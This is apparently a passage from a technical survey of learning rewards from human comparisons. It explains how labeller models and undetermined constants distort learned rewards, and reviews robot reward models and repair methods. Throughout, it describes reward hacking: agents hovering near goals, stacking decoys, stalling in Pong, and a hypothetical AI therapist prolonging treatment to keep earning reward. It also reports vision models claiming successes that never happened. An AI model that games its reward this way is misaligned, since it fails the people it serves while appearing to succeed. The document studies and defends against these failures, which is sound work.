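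Christiano and colleagues noted that the position of the rewards is "underdetermined", so they shifted the rewards to average zero. This convention carries no information about what people want, but it can change what the agent does. Suppose an agent earns one point per metre on a 100-metre course, covering the flat part at one metre per step and the last 20 metres, which are uphill, at half a metre per step. A full run takes 120 steps and averages 0.83 points per step. After subtracting that average, each flat step earns 0.17 points and each uphill step loses 0.33. The full run then earns zero, while an agent that ends the episode at the foot of the hill earns 13 points. An agent can't gain by stopping early if every episode has the same length, and Knox and colleagues suspect this is partly why researchers, including Christiano's team, so often fix the episode length.

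Knox and colleagues (2022) suggest another way to determine the constant c. They include clips that run past the end of an episode and set the reward after the end to zero. If the agent finishes on the first step of a three-step clip, that clip's sum contains c once, while an ordinary three-step clip's sum contains it three times, so comparing the two gives information about c.

Knox and colleagues tested this on people's choices about a delivery van. They scored the resulting policies on a scale where 1 is the best policy and 0 is random driving. When they left out the clips that ended early, the standard formula produced a policy that scored −12.7. When they included those clips, the formula's policy scored above 0.9. The remedy assumes that people see no value in the time after an episode ends, and the researchers aren't sure this always holds. People might value that time if, for example,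 the van could start another delivery.

### A labeller who wants to see a finish

Suppose the labeller cares only about whether the agent finishes. If the course takes 100 seconds, about 2% of two-second clips show the finish, and in about 96% of pairs neither clip does. Taken literally, the standard formula predicts that the labeller is equally likely to choose either clip in each of those pairs.

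People can judge partial progress because they can see which agent looks more likely to complete the task. In the racing game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues found that labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars. This helped the agent, since passing is hard to discover by trial and error. An agent trained on the labellers' choices did better than one trained by a similar algorithm on the game's own score.

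The choices in preference data reflect both reward and the value of a state, V, which is the reward still to come from that state. Researchers have proposed several rules for how people might combine the two.

- *Partial return* is the sum of the rewards in the clip, as in the standard formula.
- *Bootstrapped return* is the sum of the rewards in the clip plus V(end), the value of the state where the clip ends. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose this rule.
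- *Regret* is V(start) minus the bootstrapped return. It measures how much the agent has lost compared with playing perfectly from the start of the clip, so people prefer the clip with less regret. Knox and colleagues proposed this rule in 2022.

The rules can conflict completely. Suppose the agent loses one point for each step on the course until it finishes, so the value of a position is minus the number of metres left. In clip A, the agent runs from the 50-metre mark to the 52-metre mark. In clip B, it runs backwards from the 90-metre mark to the 88-metre mark.

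| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| Bootstrapped return | −50 | −14 | Practically 0% |
| Regret, with the sign reversed | 0 | −4 | 98% |

When one agent is nearer the finish but running the wrong way, and another is farther away but heading for it, a labeller who follows bootstrapped return prefers the first. A labeller who follows regret prefers the second. A designer who fits the standard formula to each labeller's choices gets two very different rewards.

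### When value becomes reward

Marklund and colleagues, whose *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, study what happens when labellers follow bootstrapped return and the designer fits the standard formula anyway. They say that a proxy *conflates* reward and value if, for some a > 0, some b and some β above 0 and up to 1,

a·r̂ + b = (1 − β)r + βV

where r is the true reward and V is its value under the best policy. In other words, apart from scale and a constant, the proxy is a blend of reward and value, and β is the share of value in it.

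Their example is the three-state task from the first section, in which the agent can stay in a halfway state, losing 1 point per step, or go on to a goal worth M points. After the goal, the agent needs 1/ε steps on average to leave the ordinary state, because each try succeeds with probability ε. Because the task never ends and the aim is to maximise the average reward per step, the undetermined constant is harmless here, and any damage comes from the blend.

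Suppose M = 20 and the proxy is correct except that it gives 1 point per step in the halfway state. An agent that keeps pursuing the goal then averages (1 + 20)ε/(1 + 2ε) points of proxy reward per step, while an agent that stays halfway averages 1 point.

| Average per step | ε = 1/15 | ε = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward, going for the goal | 1.24 | 0.21 |
| Proxy reward, staying halfway | 1 | 1 |
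| True reward, going for the goal | 1.12 | 0.19 |
| True reward, staying halfway | −1 | −1 |

With the shorter wait, the agent still goes for the goal. With the longer one, it stays halfway forever. The change comes at ε = 1/19. (Marklund and colleagues illustrate the problem with a diagram for M = 20 and ε = 1/15, in which the agent does stay halfway. The proxy in the diagram has no numbers, but it can't be this one. If it gives 0 for the ordinary state and 20 for the goal, it must give more than 1.25 for the halfway state.)

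In both columns, this proxy is a blend with only about 10% value. The agent starts to stay halfway when the share of value passes about 13% for ε = 1/15, or 6% for ε = 1/100. Such a small share is enough because the halfway state's value is nearly as high as the goal's. For ε = 1/15, if the ordinary state has a value of 0, the halfway state has 16.8 and the goal 18.9.

Marklund and colleagues prove three theorems:

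1. However small the share of value in the proxy, as long as it doesn't fall below some fixed minimum β₀, the agent stays halfway forever if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof uses ε < β₀/3 and M > 9/β₀². For a 10% blend, that means ε below 1/30 and M above 900, although the example shows that much smaller goals can be enough.
2. Under certain conditions, fitting the standard formula to a bootstrapped-return labeller's choices gives r̂ = V plus a constant. That is the extreme case, β = 1.
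3. In the three-state task, a reward learned in this way makes the agent stay halfway for any ε between 0 and 1, provided M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²).

The second theorem has a short proof. Each comparison shows two steps that start in the same state, s, and lead to different states, x and y. The labeller compares r(s) + V(x) with r(s) + V(y), so the choice depends only on V(x) − V(y). In the standard formula, the same choice depends on r̂(s) + r̂(x) and r̂(s) + r̂(y), so r̂(x) − r̂(y) must equal V(x) − V(y). If chains of such comparisons link all the states, r̂ and V can differ only by a constant.

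The proof assumes unlimited data, labellers who follow the rule exactly (apart from the logistic noise), single-step clips, and a reward that depends only on the state. The third theorem also assumes that labellers know the true values. Under these assumptions, the bound on M is very weak, about 1.08 for ε = 1/15, so the agent in the table that still went for the goal would now stay halfway. It would average 16.8 points of learned reward per step there, compared with 2.1 for going to the goal.

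Value has less influence in longer clips, because the labeller adds it once per clip but adds reward at every step. Marklund and colleagues expect the learned reward to be a blend of the two that still causes severe harm, though they don't prove it. If a clip shows a whole attempt, the labeller has no future left to guess. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, ask people to compare whole attempts partly to avoid such errors.

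The first and third theorems cover only the three-state task. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever an agent can rarely return to high-reward states but can often return to states with high value and little reward. The 100-metre course is like this if crossing the line ends the episode, since the agent can finish only once but can stay at 90 metres indefinitely.

### When the fitted reward is an advantage

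Labellers who follow regret also look ahead, but the result is much less harmful. In reinforcement learning, the *advantage* of an action is the return from taking it and then acting as well as possible, minus the return from acting as well as possible throughout. The best action in any state has an advantage of zero, and every worse action has a negative advantage. The regret of a clip is the negative sum of its advantages. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, therefore point out that when labellers follow regret, the standard formula recovers the advantage, plus the usual undetermined constant.

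On the 100-metre course, where the agent loses one point per step, the advantage is 0 for a step forward, −1 for standing still and −2 for a step back. An agent that runs straight to the finish scores 0, and any other agent that finishes scores less. An agent that stands at 90 metres for 300 steps loses 300 points. Knox and colleagues prove that if a reward's maximum is exactly zero in every state, the best policy is to take the action with the highest reward. If that reward is the true advantage, the best policies are the same as under the true reward, whatever the discount factor. Using the true advantage as the reward is the potential-based shaping described earlier, with the true value as the score of each state.

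The constant can spoil this. If it is 1.5, standing still earns half a point per step, and the agent never needs to finish. If it is −0.5, even a perfect step forward loses half a point. Suppose falling into a ditch at 10 metres ends the episode and scores 20 points less than a perfect step forward. Running the remaining 90 metres loses 45 points and falling loses only 20.5, so the agent scores higher by falling.

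Knox and colleagues tested how often this matters, using simulated labellers who followed regret on 90 small grids. They compared an agent that treated the fitted numbers as a reward and planned ahead with one that took the action with the highest number in each state, a choice the constant can't affect. The two agents performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and a rule about loops predicted the better agent in 73 of those. The rule is that the agent that plans ahead never ends the episode if some loop has a positive total, and always ends it if every loop has a negative total.

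When they shifted the numbers so that the best action in every state scored exactly zero, the differences disappeared. But they advise against this shift in practice because it could change the best policy if people actually choose by partial return. Including clips that run past the end of an episode is safer under either rule, though it moved the best scores only part of the way to zero.

Agents learned faster from the fitted advantage than from the true reward, because they got immediate feedback on how good each action was. But Knox and colleagues warn against simply trusting the standard formula, since it often gives the agent an arbitrary bias towards ending episodes or prolonging them.

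### Nearness and improvement

Marklund and colleagues end up with the worst possible policy and Knox and colleagues with a mostly harmless one because only regret, which Knox and colleagues study, subtracts the value of the starting state. Subtracting it rewards the agent for improving its position rather than for being in a high-value state near the goal. The same distinction applied to distance earlier.

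The difference is large on the 100-metre course. Suppose a designer collects single-step clips from all along the course and fits the standard formula to choices that follow bootstrapped return. Standing still at 90 metres then has a fitted reward of −11, which is −1 for the step and −10 for the distance left. Standing still at 10 metres has a fitted reward of −91. If the designer shifts the rewards so that standing still averages zero over the whole course, the agent earns about 40 points for every step it stands at 90 metres but only about 50 for the single step across the line, so standing still for two steps earns more than finishing. With choices that follow regret, standing still is one point worse than a step forward, wherever the agent is.

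If both clips start in the same state, however, V(start) cancels and the two rules predict the same choices. The second theorem assumes this kind of comparison, so its result must also depend on what the reward model can represent. Marklund and colleagues' reward model gives one number to each state. Improvement depends on where a step began as well as where it ended, so this model can't represent it and has to represent value instead. A model that scores whole steps could fit the same choices with either value or advantage. Designers should therefore give the reward model both the state before a step and the state after it, although this alone doesn't guarantee that it will learn improvement.

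The clips that people compare rarely start in the same state, and Christiano and colleagues note that theirs almost never did. What the reward model learns therefore depends on whether people give an agent credit for starting near the goal.

### What people actually do

The best evidence comes from a 2022 study by Knox and colleagues. They taught people to drive a delivery van around a grid, where each move costs $1 or $2, reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50. People then compared clips of three moves each. The final data contain 1,812 choices by 50 people.

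Partial return didn't explain these choices well. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more. The table shows how much probability each rule gave, on average, to the choices that people actually made. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the study's losses.)

| Rule | Average probability |
|---|---|
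| Coin toss | 50% |
| Partial return | 54% |
| Regret | 56% |
| Best weighting of start value, reward and end value | 58% |

Regret beats partial return, but no rule predicts individual choices with much confidence.

The weights in the last row are more revealing. With the weight on reward set to 1, the end value had a weight of 0.94 and the start value −0.53. Regret would require 1 and −1, and bootstrapped return 1 and 0, so people were about halfway between the two. Their response to value can be rewritten as

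0.94 V(end) − 0.53 V(start) = 0.53 [V(end) − V(start)] + 0.41 V(end)

If people judged single steps by both improvement and nearness to the goal, the fitted reward function would give a fair amount of reward for being near the goal, on top of the reward for getting nearer. In three-step clips, the reward for being near would be spread over three steps, so each step would get less of it.

Knox and colleagues also learned rewards from the same choices using a rule that ignores the start value, which amounts to bootstrapped return with correct values. The regret rule did as well or better at every amount of data. This comparison tests which rule is better for learning a reward, but it doesn't show that people ignore nearness.

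The study has limits. The participants had learned the exact rewards beforehand, whereas somebody comparing two half-finished programs may have a much poorer idea of how each would turn out. The researchers also removed 93 of the original 143 people for failing a test of the rules or preferring to hit a sheep, and they deliberately included many pairs on which partial return and regret disagreed.

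The delivery task also involved no luck. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) distinguishes regret from the *change in expected return*, and notes that both fit human choices better than partial return. Regret depends only on the decision, while the change in expected return also depends on how things turned out, so only the latter gives an agent extra credit for a lucky jump over a ditch. Without luck, the two are identical, so the delivery data can't show which one fits human choices better.

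The evidence for bootstrapped return is weaker. Marklund and Van Roy argue that it matches common sense. For example, a chess player may prefer a clip in which the opponent loses a queen, but only because that usually helps to win. They also cite Christiano and colleagues, who suggested that learned rewards might have produced good results with 1,400 comparisons because they anticipate later rewards. But those comparisons came from the simulated labeller, which looked only at rewards inside the clips, so we can learn little about people from them. The human labels in Enduro are better evidence, but they don't show whether people were rewarding nearness or improvement.

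In experiments with simulated labellers, Marklund and Van Roy fit a reward and a value function together, so that the value function can absorb the labeller's expectations. On a five-by-five grid, this method recovered the same reward from two labellers with the same goal, even though one wrongly believed that the robot could leave through one wall and come back through the opposite one. The method needed about 15,000 comparisons of short clips to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range.

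Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the value of the end state then cancels. If the clips also start in the same state, value cancels under all three rules, at least when chance plays no part. This suggests a simple precaution, which is to compare clips that share both their start and end states. But if the labeller cares only about finishing, two such clips are equally good, and the reward model learns nothing from comparing them.

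### Replies and conversations

Much of this matters less for a language model that learns from comparisons of single replies. Knox and colleagues (2023) explain that the usual training method treats each reply as a complete episode, even within a longer conversation. The model learns to give the reply with the highest score, regardless of later replies. An undetermined constant then adds the same amount to every reply's score, and the model can't raise its score by prolonging the conversation.

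An agent that adds up scores over many turns can score more by repeating a step towards a goal than by reaching the goal. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on choices between transcripts of professional therapy. Treatment often starts by asking the patient to resist a compulsion for about a minute, then for progressively longer. Because short periods of resistance lead towards a cure, the reward model may learn to reward them for their own sake. A cured patient stops coming, which ends the therapist's reward, so the therapist could earn more by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

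## Testing and repairing learned reward models

The first agents trained on human comparisons showed some of these problems. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, their agent for the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it could keep a rally going indefinitely. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports similar behaviour in other games. An agent in Montezuma's Revenge repeatedly moved towards a key without picking it up, and one in the detective game Private Eye kept looking left and right.

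### Training a second agent on the same reward

A learned reward model can be flawed even if the agent trained alongside it behaves well. That agent trained on a series of changing reward models, each fitted to clips of its behaviour at the time. Ibarz and colleagues therefore froze finished reward models and trained new agents on them from scratch, and some of these failed.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied this test in more detail, using simulated labellers that compared clips by their true reward. One task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged body learns to run. The researchers gave the first agent between 1 and 8 million steps of practice while keeping the number of comparisons the same. With more practice, the first agent ran better, but new agents trained on the finished reward model ran worse. A likely reason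 is that a well-practised agent supplies mostly clips of good running, so the reward model has few examples of the progress from flailing to running that a new agent has to make.

In a second task, an agent on a small grid earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The first agents rarely left that room, so the comparisons contained little about the outer one, and the reward models sometimes gave very high rewards there by accident. Some new agents did much better than the first ones, but almost as many earned close to nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models instead of using one, every new agent did at least as well as its predecessor, because accidental peaks in one model rarely coincide with peaks in the others. Averaging wouldn't remove an error that all five models share, such as a labeller's preference for work that looks nearly finished. (The amount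 of practice made no significant difference on the grid, so the HalfCheetah result may not be general.)

### Robot reward models that watch video

Recent reward models for robots score progress from video and a written instruction, so one model can serve many tasks. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such models work as a robot's only source of reward. The robots started with random movements and had no demonstrations. They reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks with SOLE-R1, a model trained to explain what has changed in a video and then estimate progress. They did so on seven tasks with GPT-5 and five with Gemini-3-Pro, both general-purpose models.

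The researchers plotted *perceived success*, the highest progress the reward model reported, against *true success*, measured by the task's own reward. High perceived success with low true success indicates reward hacking. If both are low, the reward was probably too flat or noisy to learn from. GPT-5 and Gemini mostly failed in the first way and SOLE-R1 in the second. The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and sorted the failures by their main cause:

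| Main cause of failure | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Object's state was unclear on camera | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Gave credit for looking close to success | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Reported a success that never happened | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

The third row covers near misses, such as a gripper beside a handle it hasn't pulled. SOLE-R1 usually gave these moderate scores. But its reward at each step is the current progress estimate, clipped and rescaled, so a robot can keep collecting moderate rewards by hovering, as with the per-step reward for nearness described in the section on measuring progress. Schroeder and colleagues also tried rewarding the change in progress and found the simpler reward sufficient, but it still gives the robot an incentive to hover.

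A reward model can also give the top score to a failed attempt. *ROBOREWARD* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes three mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a robotics model prompted to score attempts from 1 to 5. It gave a 5 when a robot missed a drawer's handle and left the drawer shut, but a 2 when the robot opened the drawer. It also gave a 5 when the robot held a toy monkey above a towel instead of putting it down. When prompted to describe the first video, the model generated a false account in which the gripper closed on the handle and pulled.

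Lee and colleagues trained RoboReward 8B, which had the lowest average error of the 22 models they tested. On real robots, success at moving the monkey rose from 5% to 50% with RoboReward 8B, 10% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and 75% with human scores. For the drawer, success rose from 10% to 80%, 45% and 90%, in the same order. Each figure comes from 20 trials. In simulation, robots trained with more accurate reward models also tended to succeed more often (correlation 0.83). Measuring accuracy on recorded attempts therefore seems a sensible way to choose a reward model, but it can miss a serious fault.

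### When success and failure rise together

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They counted an attempt as a *wrong-object failure* if the robot opened the upper drawer further without opening the middle one. Before training, 17.2% of attempts succeeded and 14.1% were wrong-object failures. The table shows the changes in percentage points after training on different rewards. The last column also counts attempts that opened both drawers.

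| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failure | Upper drawer opened further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| True completion, read from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

When Robometer, another published model that scores robot videos, supplied the reward, both successes and wrong-object failures rose in all five training runs. Tracking only the success rate would have missed the problem. Training on true completion left wrong-object failures practically unchanged, which points to the reward as the cause. Robometer's own recipe ends an episode when the model is confident of success, but that didn't help, because in a related experiment this success detector fired on 89% of wrong-object failures and only 73% of successes.

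The problem carried over to a physical robot. Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on a robot arm, with 120 trials for each kind of training. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with true completion. Successes rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with true completion. The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures between the two kinds of training has a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points, so its size is uncertain.

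Overall accuracy hid the fault. A common measure is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, known as the AUROC, where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Robometer scored 0.850 on the initial policy's attempts, but only 0.539 when the failures were all wrong-object ones. The overall figure is a weighted average,

A = λA_W + (1 − λ)A_N

where A_W compares successes with wrong-object failures, A_N compares them with all other failures, and λ is the wrong-object share of failures. Here λ is about 0.17, because most failed attempts achieved little, and A_N comes to about 0.91. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall accuracy would still have been about 0.76.

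RoboReward-8B's training data included videos of successful tasks paired with instructions the robot hadn't carried out, so that the model would learn to attend to the wording. The model still gave the same average score, 0.95 out of 1, to successes and to failures in which the robot acted on the wrong object. Luo and colleagues recommend training examples in which a robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

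### Which outcomes grow

To explain why both outcomes rose, Luo and colleagues use a standard result about training with a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. Let p₀(τ) be the initial policy's chance of producing an attempt τ, and r(τ) the reward for that attempt. Training looks for new chances p(τ) that maximise

average of r(τ) − β × average of log[p(τ)/p₀(τ)]

where both averages are over the new policy's attempts. The second average is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one attempt to another can't improve the result, so r(τ) − β log[p(τ)/p₀(τ)] must be the same for every attempt. Therefore

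p(τ) = p₀(τ)e^(r(τ)/β)/Z

where Z makes the chances add up to 1. Every attempt grows or shrinks by a factor that depends only on its reward and on β. With a large β, optimisation is weak and the chances change little. With a small β, the highest-scoring attempts take over.

As optimisation begins, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average over all attempts. In the drawer task, Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average and wrong-object failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was only 0.32. Both outcomes therefore became more common at the expense of the other failures, which achieved little and must have averaged about 0.18. With these three averages and β = 0.5, a value chosen to fit, the formula gives 30% successes and 23% wrong-object failures. The measured shares after training were about 27% and 25%.

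Sometimes an outcome competes with only some of the others. In a second task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a block, next to a decoy cube. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so it stacked the decoy instead of the target, and the relevant comparison was between those two outcomes. Robometer scored stacks from one position higher, whichever cube the robot had picked, so Luo and colleagues predicted that training would favour the decoy only when it stood in that position. In that arrangement, decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. In two other arrangements, they fell from 18% to zero, and the robot stacked the target in 88% and 84% of attempts.

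In all nine sets of training runs, the rule correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would grow more than they did under the true reward. The researchers made seven of these predictions before training. In a larger set of experiments with simpler policies, the gap between the average score of wrong-object failures and the overall average also predicted how much those failures would grow in the drawer task (a correlation of 0.80), while how well the model separated successes from wrong-object failures hardly predicted this growth (0.10). The evidence is strong but covers only two tasks, both studied by one team. It is not yet known how well the rule works for longer tasks, where training produces more behaviour that the initial policy never showed.

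### Near misses under the same rule

Suppose 60% of an agent's attempts are clear failures, which a reward model scores 0.1, 25% are near misses, scored 0.7, and 15% are successes, scored 0.9. Near misses and successes both score above the average of 0.37, so training makes both more common at first.

| | Clear failures | Near misses | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 25% | 15% |
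| Weak optimisation, β = 0.5 | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| Strong optimisation, β = 0.1 | 0% | 18% | 82% |

With weak optimisation, the success rate more than doubles, but near misses are still the most common outcome. The share of near misses keeps growing until the average score reaches 0.7, the score of a near miss. This happens at β ≈ 0.32, where near misses make up 40% of attempts. Stronger optimisation replaces them with successes, because successes score higher.

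Now suppose the reward model scores near misses 0.95, slightly above successes. At β = 0.2, successes still rise to 31%, but near misses reach 67%. At β = 0.1, successes fall to 27%, and they disappear as β approaches zero. Luo and colleagues saw such a reversal in the drawer task. When training concentrated on the highest-scoring behaviour, wrong-object failures came to dominate and success fell.

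These examples give every attempt of the same kind the same score, but real scores vary. Under strong optimisation, a few near misses with very high scores can matter more than the average. The formula also assumes that the agent can choose how often each kind of attempt occurs. An agent jumping over a ditch can't choose to make only lucky jumps, so in that case the designer should compare the average scores for jumping and stopping.

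### A test before training

This suggests a test that a designer can carry out before spending any time on training:

1. Run the initial policy a few hundred times under the conditions planned for evaluation.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a near miss or another failure, using the simulator's state or by watching the videos.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model, including any penalties and bonuses that training will use.
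4. Compare the average score of near misses with that of the attempts they could replace.
5. Compare near misses with successes, looking at the highest scores as well as the averages.

Luo and colleagues used the first four steps for wrong-object failures, with 120 to 512 attempts per test, compared with 5,040 for one training run. In their version, step 4 decides whether the designer should change the reward, which is necessary if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with. A reward for progress will nearly always fail step 4 for near misses, because it is meant to score them above hopeless attempts. Step 5 is therefore needed to tell whether near misses lead to completing the task or are where learning stops.

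The gap in step 5 has to be large enough for the planned strength of optimisation. If successes score g points more than near misses, the formula gives

near misses per success after training = (near misses per success before) × e^(−g/β)

In the example, there are 25/15 = 1.67 near misses per success before training, and the gap g is 0.2. Training with β = 0.5 lowers that ratio only to 1.12. For successes to outnumber near misses by nine to one, g would have to be 0.5 × ln 15, or about 1.35. A designer who can check completion separately could reach that by adding a bonus of 1.15 for completion. With β = 0.1, g would only have to be 0.27, so a bonus of 0.07 would be enough.

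The test can't reveal failures that the initial policy never produces, and averages are unreliable if only a few attempts are near misses. Training still requires a log of task completions that doesn't depend on the reward model. Training a new agent afterwards can expose faults that the first agent avoided.

### Removing credit for the wrong object

Once the test has found a fault, weaker optimisation only slows the damage. In the drawer task, wrong-object failures increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point. Luo and colleagues instead removed the credit for moving the wrong drawer. After each simulated attempt, they copied the final state, put every object that the instruction didn't name back where it had started, and re-rendered the video frames. Robometer then scored the edited frames.

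This lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Training on the edited frames raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had favoured the decoy, success rose from 19% to 82% and there were no more decoy stacks. On the physical robot, wrong-object failures were 10.8%, compared with 24.2% after training on the original scores.

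A control run supports the explanation: wrong-object failures still increased when the researchers re-rendered the frames without moving anything back. They also tried giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved, but this failed in the drawer task because successful robots often nudged the other drawers.

Editing the frames requires a simulator during training, and it doesn't help when the robot handles the right object but narrowly fails to complete the task. If the robot holds the monkey just above the towel, for example, nothing in the scene needs to be put back. Fixing this fault requires either a separate completion check or better training data.

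### Labels from failures and stalls

Many robot reward models learn from videos of successful demonstrations, with progress measured by elapsed time. A frame halfway through gets the label 0.5. Because these labels never decrease during a video, a model may learn to predict continued progress even when a robot drops what it was carrying.

Designers can turn videos of successes into examples of failure by playing parts of them backwards, cutting them short or changing the instruction. Lee and colleagues used the last two methods, which reduced their smaller model's average error from 1.450 to 0.845 on the five-point scale. Edited videos don't cover every kind of failure, though. When Schroeder and colleagues kept reversed videos but left out simulated attempts with real mistakes, reward hacking increased substantially, and robots learned to hover near objects or line up with them.

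Real failures are harder to label, because nobody knows exactly how much progress remains after a robot drops a cup. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, avoid this question. They ask annotators to mark when progress stalls, falls or recovers, and use these marks to compare moments within one attempt. The cup lying on the table after a fall should score lower than the cup held in the gripper before it. If the robot later picks the cup up again, the fallen cup should also score lower than the recovered one. For each frame with the fallen cup, the training penalty is

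max(0, p − min(p_before, p_after) + m)²

where p is the model's progress score for that frame, p_before and p_after are its scores before the fall and after the recovery, and m is a margin. If both are 0.6 and m is 0.1, any score above 0.5 incurs a penalty. Successful videos still supply labels based on time, which fix the overall scale.

In a controlled comparison on four simulated tasks, Nie and colleagues found that success averaged over training was 19.6% with time labels alone, 19.4% with added preferences between whole attempts, and 36.7% with added comparisons of moments. The difference is probably because a preference between whole attempts doesn't show when something went wrong. Comparisons of moments also worked poorly without time labels. They ordered the scores correctly most often, but the scores varied by only 0.002 within an attempt, which left almost no reward to learn from.

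The full method averaged 62.5% success on 40 simulated tasks, compared with 44.4% for rewarding only completion and 48.0% for Robometer. On real robots, 30 minutes of training produced 60.0% success on three insertion tasks, such as plugging in a cable, compared with 37.8% for Robometer. A person needed about a minute to mark events in the five imperfect attempts used for each task.

Part of the success may come from how the robots use the scores. The method adds γp′ − p to the completion reward, where p and p′ are successive progress scores, and sets the score to zero at the end of an episode. This is the potential-based shaping described earlier, so even a poor progress model shouldn't change the best policy, provided its score depends only on the state. This matters because the model still makes many mistakes. In the controlled comparison, its scores satisfied only 54% of the required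 orderings in attempts where progress fell and didn't recover, up from 42% with time labels alone.

Another way to label mistakes is to make the progress target fall. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) marked individual error frames in 3,156 robot videos. During an error, the target falls no faster than it had been rising. Afterwards, it climbs again towards the end of the stage. If progress had been rising by one percentage point per frame and reached 60%, a ten-frame error would take it to 50%. This rule is simple but arbitrary, since a dropped bottle may undo much more than ten frames of work. The videos also all end in success, so none shows an attempt that ends as a near miss.

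When a robot is rewarded for its furthest progress so far, one falsely high estimate can block later rewards. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of progress estimates of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. The false peak earns the robot 0.8 points, and it then earns nothing more until an estimate exceeds 0.9. Yong and colleagues compare each estimate with the median of its neighbours and discard isolated peaks. This removes brief errors, but not the sustained high estimates that a robot can produce by hovering convincingly.

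### Repairing a hand-written reward

Learning a reward from scratch may waste what the designer already knows. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start with a hand-written proxy and learn only a correction:

repaired reward = proxy + g

where g is a neural network that scores each step from the state before it, the action and the state after it. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), repeats four steps. It trains an agent on the current reward, collects attempts from that agent and from a *reference policy*, asks which attempt in each pair is better, and updates g. The reference policy may be an older agent or a simple set of rules. It doesn't need to be good, but it gives people something to compare with the new agent's exploits.

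Suppose a proxy reward gives one point for every metre forward and deducts nothing for going back. The trained agent scores 300 points by running in circles, while the reference policy scores 60 by running 60 metres along the course and stopping. People prefer the reference policy's run. A correction to the reward could match that preference by adding more than 240 points to the 60-metre run or by subtracting more than 240 from the circling. With the first correction, the next agent would learn to stop at 60 metres.

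PBRR favours the second option. It adds two penalties to the usual one for failing to predict people's choices. The first applies when the proxy already ranks a pair correctly, and penalises any correction to either attempt. The second applies when the proxy ranks the pair wrongly, and penalises corrections to the preferred attempt, so the correction falls mainly on the worse one. Both added penalties fade over successive updates, in case the proxy is wrong in some other way.

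Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four tasks with known faults:

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict rules when infections are low |
| Insulin doses | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health |
| Highway traffic | Rewards average speed | Cars block the ramp |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Tomatoes look watered from the sprinkler | Never waters them all |

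By the end, PBRR matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, in all four tasks. After only two updates, it was ahead in three tasks and matched learning from scratch in the fourth, traffic. Its agents also outperformed the reference policy in every task. When the researchers removed the two extra penalties, results became worse and less stable because the repaired reward was too high for the reference policy's poor actions, much as in the 60-metre example.

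The repaired rewards also trained new agents reliably, so they pass the test that McKinney and colleagues recommend. In the insulin task, however, performance eventually fell when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. A simulated labeller with access to the true reward made the choices in all these experiments. A person who mistakes a hovering hand for a grasp would give PBRR the wrong correction, and the experiments don't measure the effect of such mistakes.

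PBRR also guarantees that, with unlimited data, the best policy under the repaired reward is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that labellers make no mistakes and choose by regret, the measure of lost opportunity described in the previous section. Even then, the guarantee can be modest: if the reference policy always stops at 60 metres, an agent that does the same satisfies it.

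### Staying close to a reference policy

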